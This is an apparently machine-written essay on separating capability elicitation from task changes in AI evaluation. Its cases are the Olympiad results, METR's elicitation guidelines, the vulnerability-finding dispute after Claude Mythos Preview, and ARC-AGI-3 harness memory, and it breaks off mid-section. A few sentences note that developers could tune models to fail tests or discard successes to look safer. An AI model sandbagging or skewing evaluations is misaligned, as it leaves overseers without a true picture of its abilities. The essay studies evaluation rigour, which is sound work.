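# Telling capability elicitation from a change of task in AI evaluation

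## What a capability test measures and what elicitation may change

Capability elicitation means adjusting an AI model's prompts, tools, surrounding code and sometimes its training so that a test shows what the model can do. Much of this work removes obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, if a model fails a programming exercise because the test software cut off half the instructions, the failure is not evidence of how well it can program. Other changes make the exercise itself easier, and the score then measures performance on that easier exercise. The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart in a table of results because both appear as a changed setup and a higher score.

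The record of AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for young mathematicians, includes both changes in elicitation and changes of task. Students get three problems on each of two days and have four and a half hours a day to solve them, using pen and paper and without help. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems and earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so people first translated the problems by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others. AlphaProof also kept training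 during the contest, on variations it generated of the contest problems. In his first impressions, Terence Tao, a mathematician and former Olympiad gold medallist, called it great work but said the method still needed "genuinely significant amounts of compute per problem" and human assistance with the formalisation.

A year later, the conditions were much closer to the students'. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a Google DeepMind language model that read the official problem text, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and finished within the four and a half hours. It solved five problems for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, and IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model that worked under the students'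 time limits and without tools or internet, but three former medallists, not IMO coordinators, graded its proofs.

Some differences remained. The Google DeepMind team had given its model a curated corpus of solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. The IMO confirmed only the answers. The mathematician Emily Riehl reports in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing was used and whether humans were involved.

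After the 2025 contest, Tao wrote that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance a system gets and with how people report its results, rather than being a single quantity that puts a given task either within reach or out of reach. He used human contestants as an example. The leader of a national team could give the students several days per question, rewrite the questions in an easier format, or allow textbooks and algebra software. The leader could also let the six students pool their progress, steer them towards promising approaches, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody finds one. The students would still write every solution, but a team that might not reliably reach bronze under the standard rules could, Tao wrote, reliably reach gold under some of these changes. He added that he had no single company's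 result in mind.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), which preserves his full list, also replies to it. The essay accepts the objections as valid but argues that they matter mainly for comparisons within a narrow band of ability, because nearly any high-school student given most of the help on the list would still score zero. Neither side offers data. The reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the 2025 results outright. It is less useful to an evaluator who wants to know what an already strong system can do unaided, because such a system falls within the band where the conditions decide the score.

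By 2026 some of the conditions on Tao's list were explicitly prohibited. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) each reported a full 42 points, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Xiaohongshu said the rules barred human intervention during the test, including hints, edits to the answers and choosing among several solutions. The companies did not publish enough for an outsider to compare their computing resources or number of attempts.

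### Construct, task, harness, scaffold

A construct is the skill or ability that a test's designers want to measure, as distinct from the score the test produces. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, with a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a certain textbook. In the paper's example, a system answers 15 of 20 Olympiad problems correctly. This measurement of 75 per cent gives fair support to the claim that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, and much weaker support to the claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert does. A claim needs more evidence the further its subject is from what the evaluator measured.

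The task is what the test-taker receives, what it may do, what counts as success, and how much time or computing it may use. The Olympiad's limit of four and a half hours is part of the task. The harness is all the code around the model. It presents the task, carries out the model's actions, keeps its memory and grades the result. The scaffold is the part of the harness that helps the model act, such as prompts, tools, memory and planning loops. Elicitation changes the model's prompts, tools or training so that a test shows what the model can do on an unchanged task. A construct change alters the task so that success no longer requires the skill the designers wanted to measure.

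Evaluators elicit because a weak harness understates what a model can do. A language model on its own only produces text, so its ability to repair a program depends partly on whether the harness lets it run the program and see the error messages. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, gives three more reasons in its March 2024 example guidelines for elicitation. Somebody may later improve the model, for instance after its developer releases it openly or a thief copies it. Users of a widely available model will try far more prompts and tools than any evaluator can. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while leaving most of the underlying ability intact, which is harder to do when the evaluator actively works against it. METR therefore aims for the score that a moderate amount of further work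 could reach, but accepts that the evaluator will not do all of that work in advance.

### Accommodations and modifications

Educational testing has long faced the same problem, mostly when testing people who have disabilities or a different first language. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, distinguish two kinds of change to a test. An accommodation changes how the test presents its questions or how the test-taker responds, without changing the construct the test measures, so the score remains comparable with everyone else's. A modification changes the construct, and therefore what the score means.

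A pupil with dyslexia who scores low on a mathematics test made up of word problems may be weak at mathematics or slow at reading, and the examiner cannot tell which from the score. If a helper reads the questions aloud, the score reflects the pupil's mathematics. If the helper reads the passage aloud in a reading test, however, the score measures listening comprehension. The helper does the same thing in both tests, so classifying the help requires knowing what each test is for. Even then, examiners can disagree. Someone who counts decoding print as part of reading will call the help a modification, while someone who cares only about understanding a text, whether read or heard, may call it an accommodation.

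The translators of 2024 resemble that helper. If the construct is the ability to find proofs, translating the problems into formal language looks like an accommodation, and not a generous one, since Lean rejects gaps that a human grader might forgive. If the construct is the ability to do what Olympiad contestants do, it includes reading and understanding the problem, so the translation is a modification. The importance of the three days also depends on the claim. They matter little if the claim is that the system can find such proofs at all, but a great deal if it is being compared with students who had four and a half hours for three problems.

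The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fail to measure its intended construct. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of what it should cover. Construct-irrelevant variance means test-takers' scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Salaudeen and colleagues raise both problems when they ask whether solving Olympiad problems captures "all components of reasoning and only components of reasoning". The test underrepresents reasoning if it misses some components, and its scores contain irrelevant variance if they also depend on something other than reasoning.

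Messick divided irrelevant variance into irrelevant difficulty, such as heavy reading demands in a test of science knowledge, and irrelevant easiness, such as wording that gives the answer away. In AI evaluation, good elicitation removes irrelevant difficulty, but elicitation that goes too far adds irrelevant easiness. If the harness takes over a step that belonged to the skill, that part of the construct also goes untested. A single change can both remove irrelevant difficulty and add irrelevant easiness, as when a new tool fixes a formatting problem and also narrows down where the answer lies.

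All of this assumes that someone has defined the construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that language model researchers tend to skip that step and go straight to a benchmark for something as broad as "reasoning", often with data chosen for its availability. He recommends that they first set out how the construct relates to narrower tasks and to neighbouring abilities such as working memory, an approach that goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Such an account would show in advance which steps a harness may take over during elicitation. If it includes planning in reasoning, a scaffold that supplies the plan removes part of what the test is meant to measure.

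### What a score bounds

The argument can be put formally. Write s(M, H, T) for the probability that model M, with harness H, succeeds at task T. Define the model's ability at the task, A(M, T), as the highest value that s(M, H, T) reaches under any harness that leaves T unchanged. For every such harness it follows at once that

s(M, H, T) ≤ A(M, T).

A success is therefore a lower bound on ability. If one unusual scaffold gets the model to 60 per cent on the unchanged task, the model's ability on that task is at least 60 per cent, however many other scaffolds fail, so evaluators may try as many prompts and tools as they like and keep the best result. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because nobody can try every scaffold and an untried one might do better.

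In practice, the bound can be too high, because an evaluator sees a finite number of runs and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose two harnesses each succeed half the time, and the evaluator tries each on 20 questions. The better of the two results will average about 56 per cent by luck. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure it on another, as METR recommends. The grading must also be sound, and the model must not have memorised the solutions.

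Now let T′ be an easier version of the task, in the sense that any model able to do T can also do T′. Two inequalities hold:

s(M, H, T′) ≤ A(M, T′) and A(M, T) ≤ A(M, T′).

The score on T′ and the ability at T both lie below A(M, T′), but either can be the higher of the two. A model may score 95 per cent on T′ and have no ability at T. The easier task, T′, is informative mainly when a model fails it despite good elicitation, which is evidence, though not proof, that the model cannot do T.

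The exception is a system that converts T into T′ by itself. Let r be the probability that the system correctly converts T into the easier T′, and q the probability that it then solves T′. Its ability at T is at least r × q. If q is 90 per cent and r is 10 per cent, this lower bound is only 9 per cent. An evaluator who does the conversion for the system measures only q.

In the 2024 case, r is the formalisation. Google DeepMind had adapted a Gemini model to translate problems into formal statements and used it to build a library of about a million training problems, but people translated the contest problems. The 28 points are therefore a lower bound on the two systems' ability to prove formally stated Olympiad problems in up to three days, but not on their ability to do the contest as students sit it. The 2025 systems started from the official text and kept to the time limit, which closed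 those two gaps, but a time limit does not restrict how much computing is done within it. Tao had covered this case too, with an imaginary machine that gives the students months or years while four and a half hours pass in the hall.

The formula s(M, H, T) does not show where the harness ends and the task begins. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a behaviour v as p(v | π, θ), where θ stands for the properties of the system and π for everything relevant in its context. π can include time for deliberation and the availability of tools, as well as the demands of the problem itself. This notation has one term for context, whereas s(M, H, T) has two, so someone has to decide which features belong in H and which in T. The memory settings in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games are disputed for this reason. Voudouris and colleagues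 would have evaluators vary the conditions and report how the probability of success changes. For the Olympiad, that would mean reporting scores at four and a half hours, one day and three days, with and without translation, instead of a single medal. This would require many more runs, but it would make many arguments about a "fair" setup unnecessary, since readers could look up the conditions that matter to the claim they are assessing.

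### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's guidelines give a procedure for applying these ideas. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which consists of some training in following instructions and using tools, and the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the scaffold lets the model reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The evaluator then studies the remaining failures on a development set of tasks, sorts them into three categories and works on them before running the model on a separate test set.

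Spurious failures are those that do not reflect the model's ability. They can be fixed with a small amount of training, scaffold work or debugging, and a fix that works on one kind of task works on nearly all others. METR's examples include agent code that accidentally truncates the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. When the model's disposition causes the failure, an attentive person with no subject expertise should be able to spot and correct it. The evaluator fixes every spurious failure, even one that first appears on the test set.

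Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in the task. The evaluator makes an honest attempt to reduce these failures on the development set and normally counts any that remain on the test set. Tradeoffs fall between spurious and real failures because they are easy to fix on any one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent might check each step so carefully that it exhausts its budget. Hurrying would improve its performance on that task but hurt it on tasks that require more care. METR lets evaluators either fix tradeoffs as they would spurious failures or try to reduce them during development and then count those that remain.

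METR's treatment of missing knowledge is the most useful part for telling elicitation from a change of task. A failure is spurious if the model lacks a fact that one paragraph, included in the prompt for every task, could supply, such as today's date or how its tools work. The failure is real if the model lacks a fact, hint or piece of advice specific to a particular task. For example, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 geometry problem by adding a point E to the diagram, placed so that a certain angle became a right angle, which produced the similar triangles that the proof needed. If a person had suggested that point, the hint would have helped with only that problem, and a system's need for it would have counted as a real failure under METR's definition. The general Olympiad advice that Gemini received in 2025 is harder to classify. The same text was used for all six problems, but it would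 be of little use outside competition mathematics, and METR's definition of a spurious failure requires a fix that carries over to almost any task.

METR makes an exception to the rule when the people who attempted a task for comparison relied on information that the model never had, such as a fact that narrowed down the possible solutions. METR classes this as a bug in the task, so the model's failure counts as spurious. An evaluator may therefore supply a task-specific fact if the human test-takers had it too, because this gives the model the same task that the humans did.

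The procedure does not always produce a lower bound in the strict sense. METR allows evaluators to count a spurious failure as a success without fixing the fault and rerunning the task. The "success" is then a prediction about what a repaired system would do. Evaluators may also count certain real failures as successes. This is defensible for METR's purpose, because a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high when estimating the danger from a model. But anyone citing the result as something the model has done should first exclude these runs.

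METR is also more reluctant to discard successes than failures, because a developer could make a model look safer by declaring its successes spurious. It recommends that evaluators alter and rerun a task over a suspected spurious success only if the code clearly departs from the task's specification, or if people who attempt the task again find it significantly easier than the original human test-takers did. The second condition is in effect a check for an easier task, with difficulty measured by human effort.

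METR based its three categories of failure on its staff's experience of which failures had seemed easy to fix. When it published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation using the method. Nor had it shown by experiment that the three kinds of failure form natural groups or respond to fixes as METR predicted. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The assumption that most needs testing is that a fix for a spurious failure carries over to nearly every other task. An evaluator could test this by applying the fix to tasks that were not used to design it.

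## Finding software vulnerabilities when the faulty function is handed over

Under METR's guidelines, a model that needs a hint specific to one task has failed that task. In April 2026 several security companies began to argue over a hint of this kind for finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a program or take control of it. The hint identified the function containing the flaw. A function is a named block of code, often only a few dozen lines long.

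The argument began on 7 April, when the AI company Anthropic announced its language model Claude Mythos Preview. At first, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Critics concentrated on two of them. A 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, a free operating system, is fairly simple because the code just copies data from a network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, is subtler because a reader has to connect a missing check, arithmetic that wraps round when numbers get too large, and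 a pointer that ends up empty.

Anthropic's scaffold started from the whole project. The model ranked the source files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies of it then each concentrated on one file, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy could read other files, run the program and test for suspected bugs, and a final copy reviewed the reports. People designed this procedure, but it used no knowledge of where a bug was, and it was the same for FreeBSD and OpenBSD. It scanned hundreds of FreeBSD files over several hours. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

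Within two days, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, published a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the faulty FreeBSD function and asked eight cheap models whether it contained any vulnerabilities. He told them that the function handles credentials from the network and takes the length of the data from the incoming message. Each model answered in a single response, without tools. All eight found the bug, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results on the OpenBSD function ranged from a full reconstruction by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b to Qwen3 32B's statement that the code was "robust".

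Fort acknowledged that these were "not end-to-end autonomous repo-scale discovery tests", that the prompts often contained hints, and that the scores were "an upper bound on what they'd achieve in a fully autonomous scan". On FreeBSD this bound is 100 per cent, so it doesn't rule out any level of autonomous performance. On OpenBSD the scores aren't strictly an upper bound, since Kimi K2, for example, produced a much more complete analysis after two follow-up prompts. Yet Fort also concludes that "discovery-grade" abilities are broadly accessible, although discovery includes finding the faulty function, which the test skipped.

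Some readers went further, including The Decoder, which covered the results under a headline about the myth of Mythos crumbling. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), on Schneier on Security, described a smaller, cheaper model that needs "more scaffolding from the prompter" but is "just as good". If the prompter supplies that help, the result should be credited to both the prompter and the model.

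### The whole file against the function alone

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much knowing the location helps. Semgrep, which sells software for scanning code, tested five models on each bug, giving them the whole file in one condition and only the faulty function in the other. Each model had eight runs per condition, and the prompt amounted to "find the vulnerability in this file". For FreeBSD, the table below counts the runs that named the right function as the main finding and described the mechanism. For OpenBSD, it counts the runs that named the right function first and identified at least two of the bug's three components.

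| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run records, which differ from its published totals by one run for some models. Runs were graded on whether they identified the right components, so a DeepSeek run that identified all three parts of the OpenBSD bug received full marks even though it then concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep flags that run as a false negative.

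Running a task with and without guidance can show which step a model fails at. Opus 4.6 understood the FreeBSD bug every time it was given only the faulty function. When given the whole file, it mentioned the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting a different bug, so its difficulty was in choosing what to report. Gemini failed on the OpenBSD function even when given nothing else, so finding the location was not its main obstacle.

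Naming the right function means little when the model has received only one. Gemini named the isolated FreeBSD function as faulty in all eight runs without explaining the mechanism, and a model that reports a flaw in any code would do the same. Isolating the function can also make part of the task harder. No run in either condition earned the top FreeBSD score, which required the size of the overflow or the limit that determines it. That limit is set outside the function, so providing only the function removed a relevant fact as well as the distractions.

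Semgrep concludes that none of the models finds the two bugs "without extremely revealing hints". Eight runs are too few to support that conclusion, because a model with a true success rate of 31 per cent would fail eight times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The whole-file condition also differed somewhat from Anthropic's task, although Semgrep says it followed Anthropic's method. Semgrep supplied a file that it knew to be faulty, whereas Mythos had to choose its files.

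### What AISLE's prompts gave away

Semgrep also says that AISLE succeeded by giving the models a precise description of how each vulnerability works. Fort's account of the prompts only partly supports this. The FreeBSD prompt included the fact that the length came from the network, which hints at where to look for a flaw, but left out that a check on the length was missing.

AISLE's OpenBSD hint, which Fort quotes as "consider wraparound behavior", revealed more because it pointed to the part of the bug that Semgrep's models found hardest to identify by themselves. In Semgrep's 40 function-only runs, going by the abbreviations in its records, the models identified the missing check 32 times, the empty pointer 29 times and the wraparound 4 times. Even with the hint, only one of AISLE's eight models reconstructed the whole bug, so the hint neither fully described the vulnerability nor made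 finding it reliable. Later prompts in the FreeBSD test supplied detailed facts about the system's defences, but Fort used those prompts to ask whether an attacker could use the bug after the models had already found it.

Whether handing over the function changes the task depends on the claim being tested. A company that wants to know if a model can review a function a programmer has just edited would hand it over anyway, and AISLE's test is close to that job. Handing it over does change the task if the claim is that a model can discover unknown bugs in an operating system, because someone who already knew where the bug was has done part of the work by picking out the function.

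### The repaired function as a control

A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. Chase Brower, a user of the social network X, gave the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and extended it by running each of six models three times on the faulty version and three times on the repaired one.

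The models found the bug in all 18 runs on the faulty function. In 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired function, they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 made this error in every run, Codestral in two and Qwen3 32B in one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all its runs on both versions. The most common mistake was to claim that a negative length could pass the new check, although the code stores the length as a type of number that cannot be negative.

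The three models that were wrong every time answered "vulnerable" in both cases, so their verdicts don't indicate whether this function is faulty. Their explanations of the original bug were still somewhat useful, because they identified the unchecked copy and how little space was left for it. But someone who didn't already know the answer would also have had to check an equally confident explanation of a bug that did not exist. Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities.

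Three correct answers are also weak evidence in favour of GPT-OSS-120b. A model with a false-alarm rate of 63 per cent would pass three such checks about one time in twenty. Another of Fort's tests used a short, harmless program that resembles a textbook vulnerability. GPT-OSS-120b called the code critical, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b correctly identified it as safe.

### Locating, recognising and sorting

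The product r × q, used earlier for the translated Olympiad problems, also applies here. In this case, r is the probability that a system picks out the faulty function for close examination, and q is the probability that it then recognises the bug. If r were 2 per cent and q were 90 per cent, the system would complete the full task 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8 per cent of the time. An evaluator who handed over the function would report 90 per cent, which is fifty times as high.

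Evaluators have to measure q on functions the system selected itself, with the context it would actually have, because a function isolated by hand and given a well-chosen sentence of background may produce a higher q than the same function in the middle of a long file.

A success rate of 1.8 per cent may still be useful to someone who can make many attempts. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84 per cent. Someone then has to pick out the correct report. Anthropic could do much of this automatically because its agents ran the programs with a tool that detects memory errors as they occur. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6 and sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were genuine. Anyone doing the task for real can use the same tool, so using it does not reveal where the bug is.

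A system can also raise r by examining every function, but false alarms then become the main problem. Suppose one function in 10,000 is faulty and the model wrongly flags half of the sound ones. A full scan then produces about 5,000 false findings alongside the true one. Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent to leave about ten false findings for each true one.

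AISLE's false-alarm rate of 12 in 18 cannot be used directly in this calculation, because it comes from a repaired function that differs from a real bug by a single check, and most functions in an operating system look much less suspicious. The repaired code is a demanding test of whether a model understands the bug, but measuring how many false alarms a reviewer would face requires a scan of ordinary code.

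### When the pipeline does the narrowing

Fort answers the main objection by arguing that a good scaffold narrows the search by itself. Anthropic's does this when it ranks the files, and he says AISLE's does too. Focused input is therefore a normal product of the system and need not come from a person who knows the answer. This is a good reply in principle, because if the software raises r without help, the system deserves the credit. However, the eight-model test did not measure the narrowing step.

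Fort then tried to measure it in *System Over Model*. He built a scanner in which a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, uses the briefing to look for bugs, and reviews each finding several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. The prompts contain general advice on memory errors, with examples. The scanner processes every file separately, so it doesn't choose where to look.

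He first ran six models on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD bug. Each model found the bug in at least one of its three runs. On the repaired file, the models falsely reported this bug in only one of 18 runs, though he did not count other false findings in the file against them. With the bare prompt and the isolated function, GPT-OSS-20b had found the bug in all three runs but had also wrongly flagged the repaired version in all three. In the pipeline, with the whole file, it found the bug in two of three runs and passed the repaired version in all three. The samples are tiny, but this is direct evidence that the surrounding system can correct a weakness in a model.

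Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to scan the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has roughly 35,000 files, and hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. He ranked them by confidence, examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was still investigating another, about 26 years old, when he published. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100 in model fees.

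The full scan received no hint about where to look and found at least one real bug that the maintainers had not fixed, but it didn't repeat the discovery that started the dispute. Fort argues that scanning any directory containing the faulty file would give the same detection result, since the scanner treats each file separately. That is true for detecting the bug, but scanning a larger directory also produces more false findings, and he doesn't report where the known bug ranks in a full list. He also doesn't report that his scan of OpenBSD recovered the 27-year-old bug.

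### Later replications

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested an intermediate case. Vidoc, which sells a tool for finding vulnerabilities, chose the file and let the model divide it into sections for separate agents to examine. The FreeBSD prompt named the faulty function and its exact lines, but the model had produced that assignment itself, as section 30 of 42, and the agents could consult other files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD bug in three of three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug three times, but GPT-5.4 never found it.

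Semgrep's Opus 4.6 had failed all eight whole-file runs on OpenBSD. Vidoc Security says it used the same division into sections unless otherwise noted. If it did so on OpenBSD, the model needed a better way of working through the file more than it needed to know the bug's location. Dividing the file this way is elicitation by METR's standard, because the same method works on other files and doesn't reveal the answer. However, Vidoc reports no false alarms from the other sections, and people who knew the answer still chose the file. Vidoc puts the cost at under $30 per file. At close to that price, scanning all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel would cost about a million dollars, so choosing files well is a substantial part of the job.

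clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* took the search up to a subsystem of about 50 files. The author, who teaches a course on using AI for this kind of work, ran AISLE's scanner with two open models. Neither final list contained the FreeBSD bug. Gemma 4 31B had invented a safety check that was not in the code. GPT-OSS-20b had flagged the bug, but the scanner's reviewing rounds disagreed about it and dropped it.

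When the relevant steps were repeated, Gemma found the bug in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 further attempts. The first failures were partly bad luck, and a single run would have been misleading about either model.

The false alarms were harder to remove. clearbluejar checked all 30 findings from the Gemma run against the code and found one real defect, which was not the FreeBSD bug. An extra stage used the same model to check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, and this cut the list to five. The stage also kept the FreeBSD bug in all five trials, but clearbluejar had supplied that finding separately. The parts therefore work when tested one at a time, but these tests don't show a complete run that starts with 50 files and ends with a short list containing the bug.

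| Test of the FreeBSD bug | What people supplied | Result by the test's own criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | The whole project | Mythos found it after scanning hundreds of files |
| clearbluejar | A subsystem of about 50 files | Absent from both final lists; found in most repeats of single steps |
| Semgrep, whole file | The faulty file | Opus 4.6: 0 of 8; GPT-5.4: 2 of 8 |
| Fort, scanner | The faulty file | Six models: 1 to 3 of 3 runs each |
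| Vidoc Security | The faulty file, which the model divided up | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 each |
| Semgrep, function only | The faulty function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4: 8 of 8 each |
| Fort, bare prompt | The faulty function and facts about its input | 8 of 8 models |

### A claim about a system or about a model

Fort's kernel scan supports the claim that a system combining a cheap model, specialised prompts, repeated review, stronger coding assistants and people who can judge the results can find real bugs in FreeBSD without being told where they are. It also supports the modest claim that GPT-5.4-nano can flag real flaws when the software gives it each file in turn. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4-nano is as capable as Mythos. The choice of model mattered even in Fort's own pipeline. On a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, GPT-5.4 succeeded in three of three runs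 and the nano version in one. Fort picked that example because the models detected it relatively reliably, and he says that none of them found some of the other vulnerabilities.

To separate the model's contribution from the system's, an evaluator has to change one while keeping the other fixed. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic did this by running several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grading the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the first level in at most 175 cases and the second in about 100, with a single crash at the third. Mythos produced 595 crashes at the first two levels and ten at the highest. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model itself had improved, although Anthropic supplied the entry points and was testing its own product.

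Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic benefits if the model matters most, while AISLE benefits if the system does. Fort's later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, promotes AISLE in its title. Vidoc recommends its own product at the end of its article. Semgrep's experiment favours combining language models with conventional code analysis, which is Semgrep's business, and Semgrep (2026) discloses that it gets early access to models from AI developers and received a grant from OpenAI. These interests don't invalidate the measurements, but they may help explain why the headlines make stronger claims than the tables support.

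Evidence from software maintainers is less affected by this problem. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, says on his blog that AISLE and two other AI tools were the main source of 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, all before Mythos first scanned curl (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). This is good evidence that complete systems built on other models were already useful, but it doesn't show how they compare with Mythos, because Mythos searched the code after those bugs had been fixed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies using Mythos and its competitors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and separated real vulnerabilities from noise.

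None of the tests in the table puts Mythos and a small model through the same search of a whole codebase. A fair comparison would give both the same scaffold, budget and human reviewers, and would count true findings, false findings and missed bugs. Counting missed bugs requires code whose flaws people have already catalogued. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* partly meets these requirements, with 275 human-reviewed labels in four codebases for a type of flaw that lets one user of a web application access another's data.

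## Memory settings in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games

The disputed settings in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, control how much of its earlier thinking a model still has when it chooses its next move. They give the model no information about any game, unlike the disputed hint in the vulnerability tests, which told the model where to look. Changing the settings raised the best score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

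The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to learn by playing what the keys do, what the shapes are and how to win. In one public game, which Lehmann and Vahdati describe in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), small patterned tiles show which neighbours should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

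The score depends on how many actions the player uses. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for a level, h, is the upper-median number of actions among the people who finished it, for example the third-best result out of five. A system that finishes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 115 per cent. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Unfinished levels earn nothing, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100 per cent. The overall score is the average across games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason, take notes or run programs between moves without losing points.

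ARC Prize says the games test four components of "agentic intelligence". Exploration means getting information by acting. Modelling means turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out which states are worth reaching without being told the goal. Planning and execution means finding a route to the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens. ARC Prize does not list memory as a component, although a player can hardly do any of the four over a hundred moves without it.

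ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. ARC Prize tests commercial models on one hidden set, and official scores come from that set. It calls the set semi-private because the models' providers receive the games during testing. The other hidden set is for a competition.

### What the official harness discarded

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must resend any earlier information the model is to use. For each move, the official harness sent the current grid as text, along with a record of earlier moves. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a visible reply that ended with an action. The harness carried out the action, added the visible reply to the record and discarded the private reasoning. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. At about 4,000 characters per grid, the record could hold roughly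 forty grids, and fewer in games that return several frames of animation after a move.

According to the official prompt, the model's whole visible reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could preserve a conclusion by writing it there. To keep the conclusion longer, the model had to repeat it before the old message dropped out of the context.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress because it had to interpret the game afresh every turn. OpenAI staff then ran the games through the company's own API with two settings switched on. Retained reasoning sends the model's earlier private reasoning back to it with each new request. Compaction replaces old history with a summary when the conversation gets too long.

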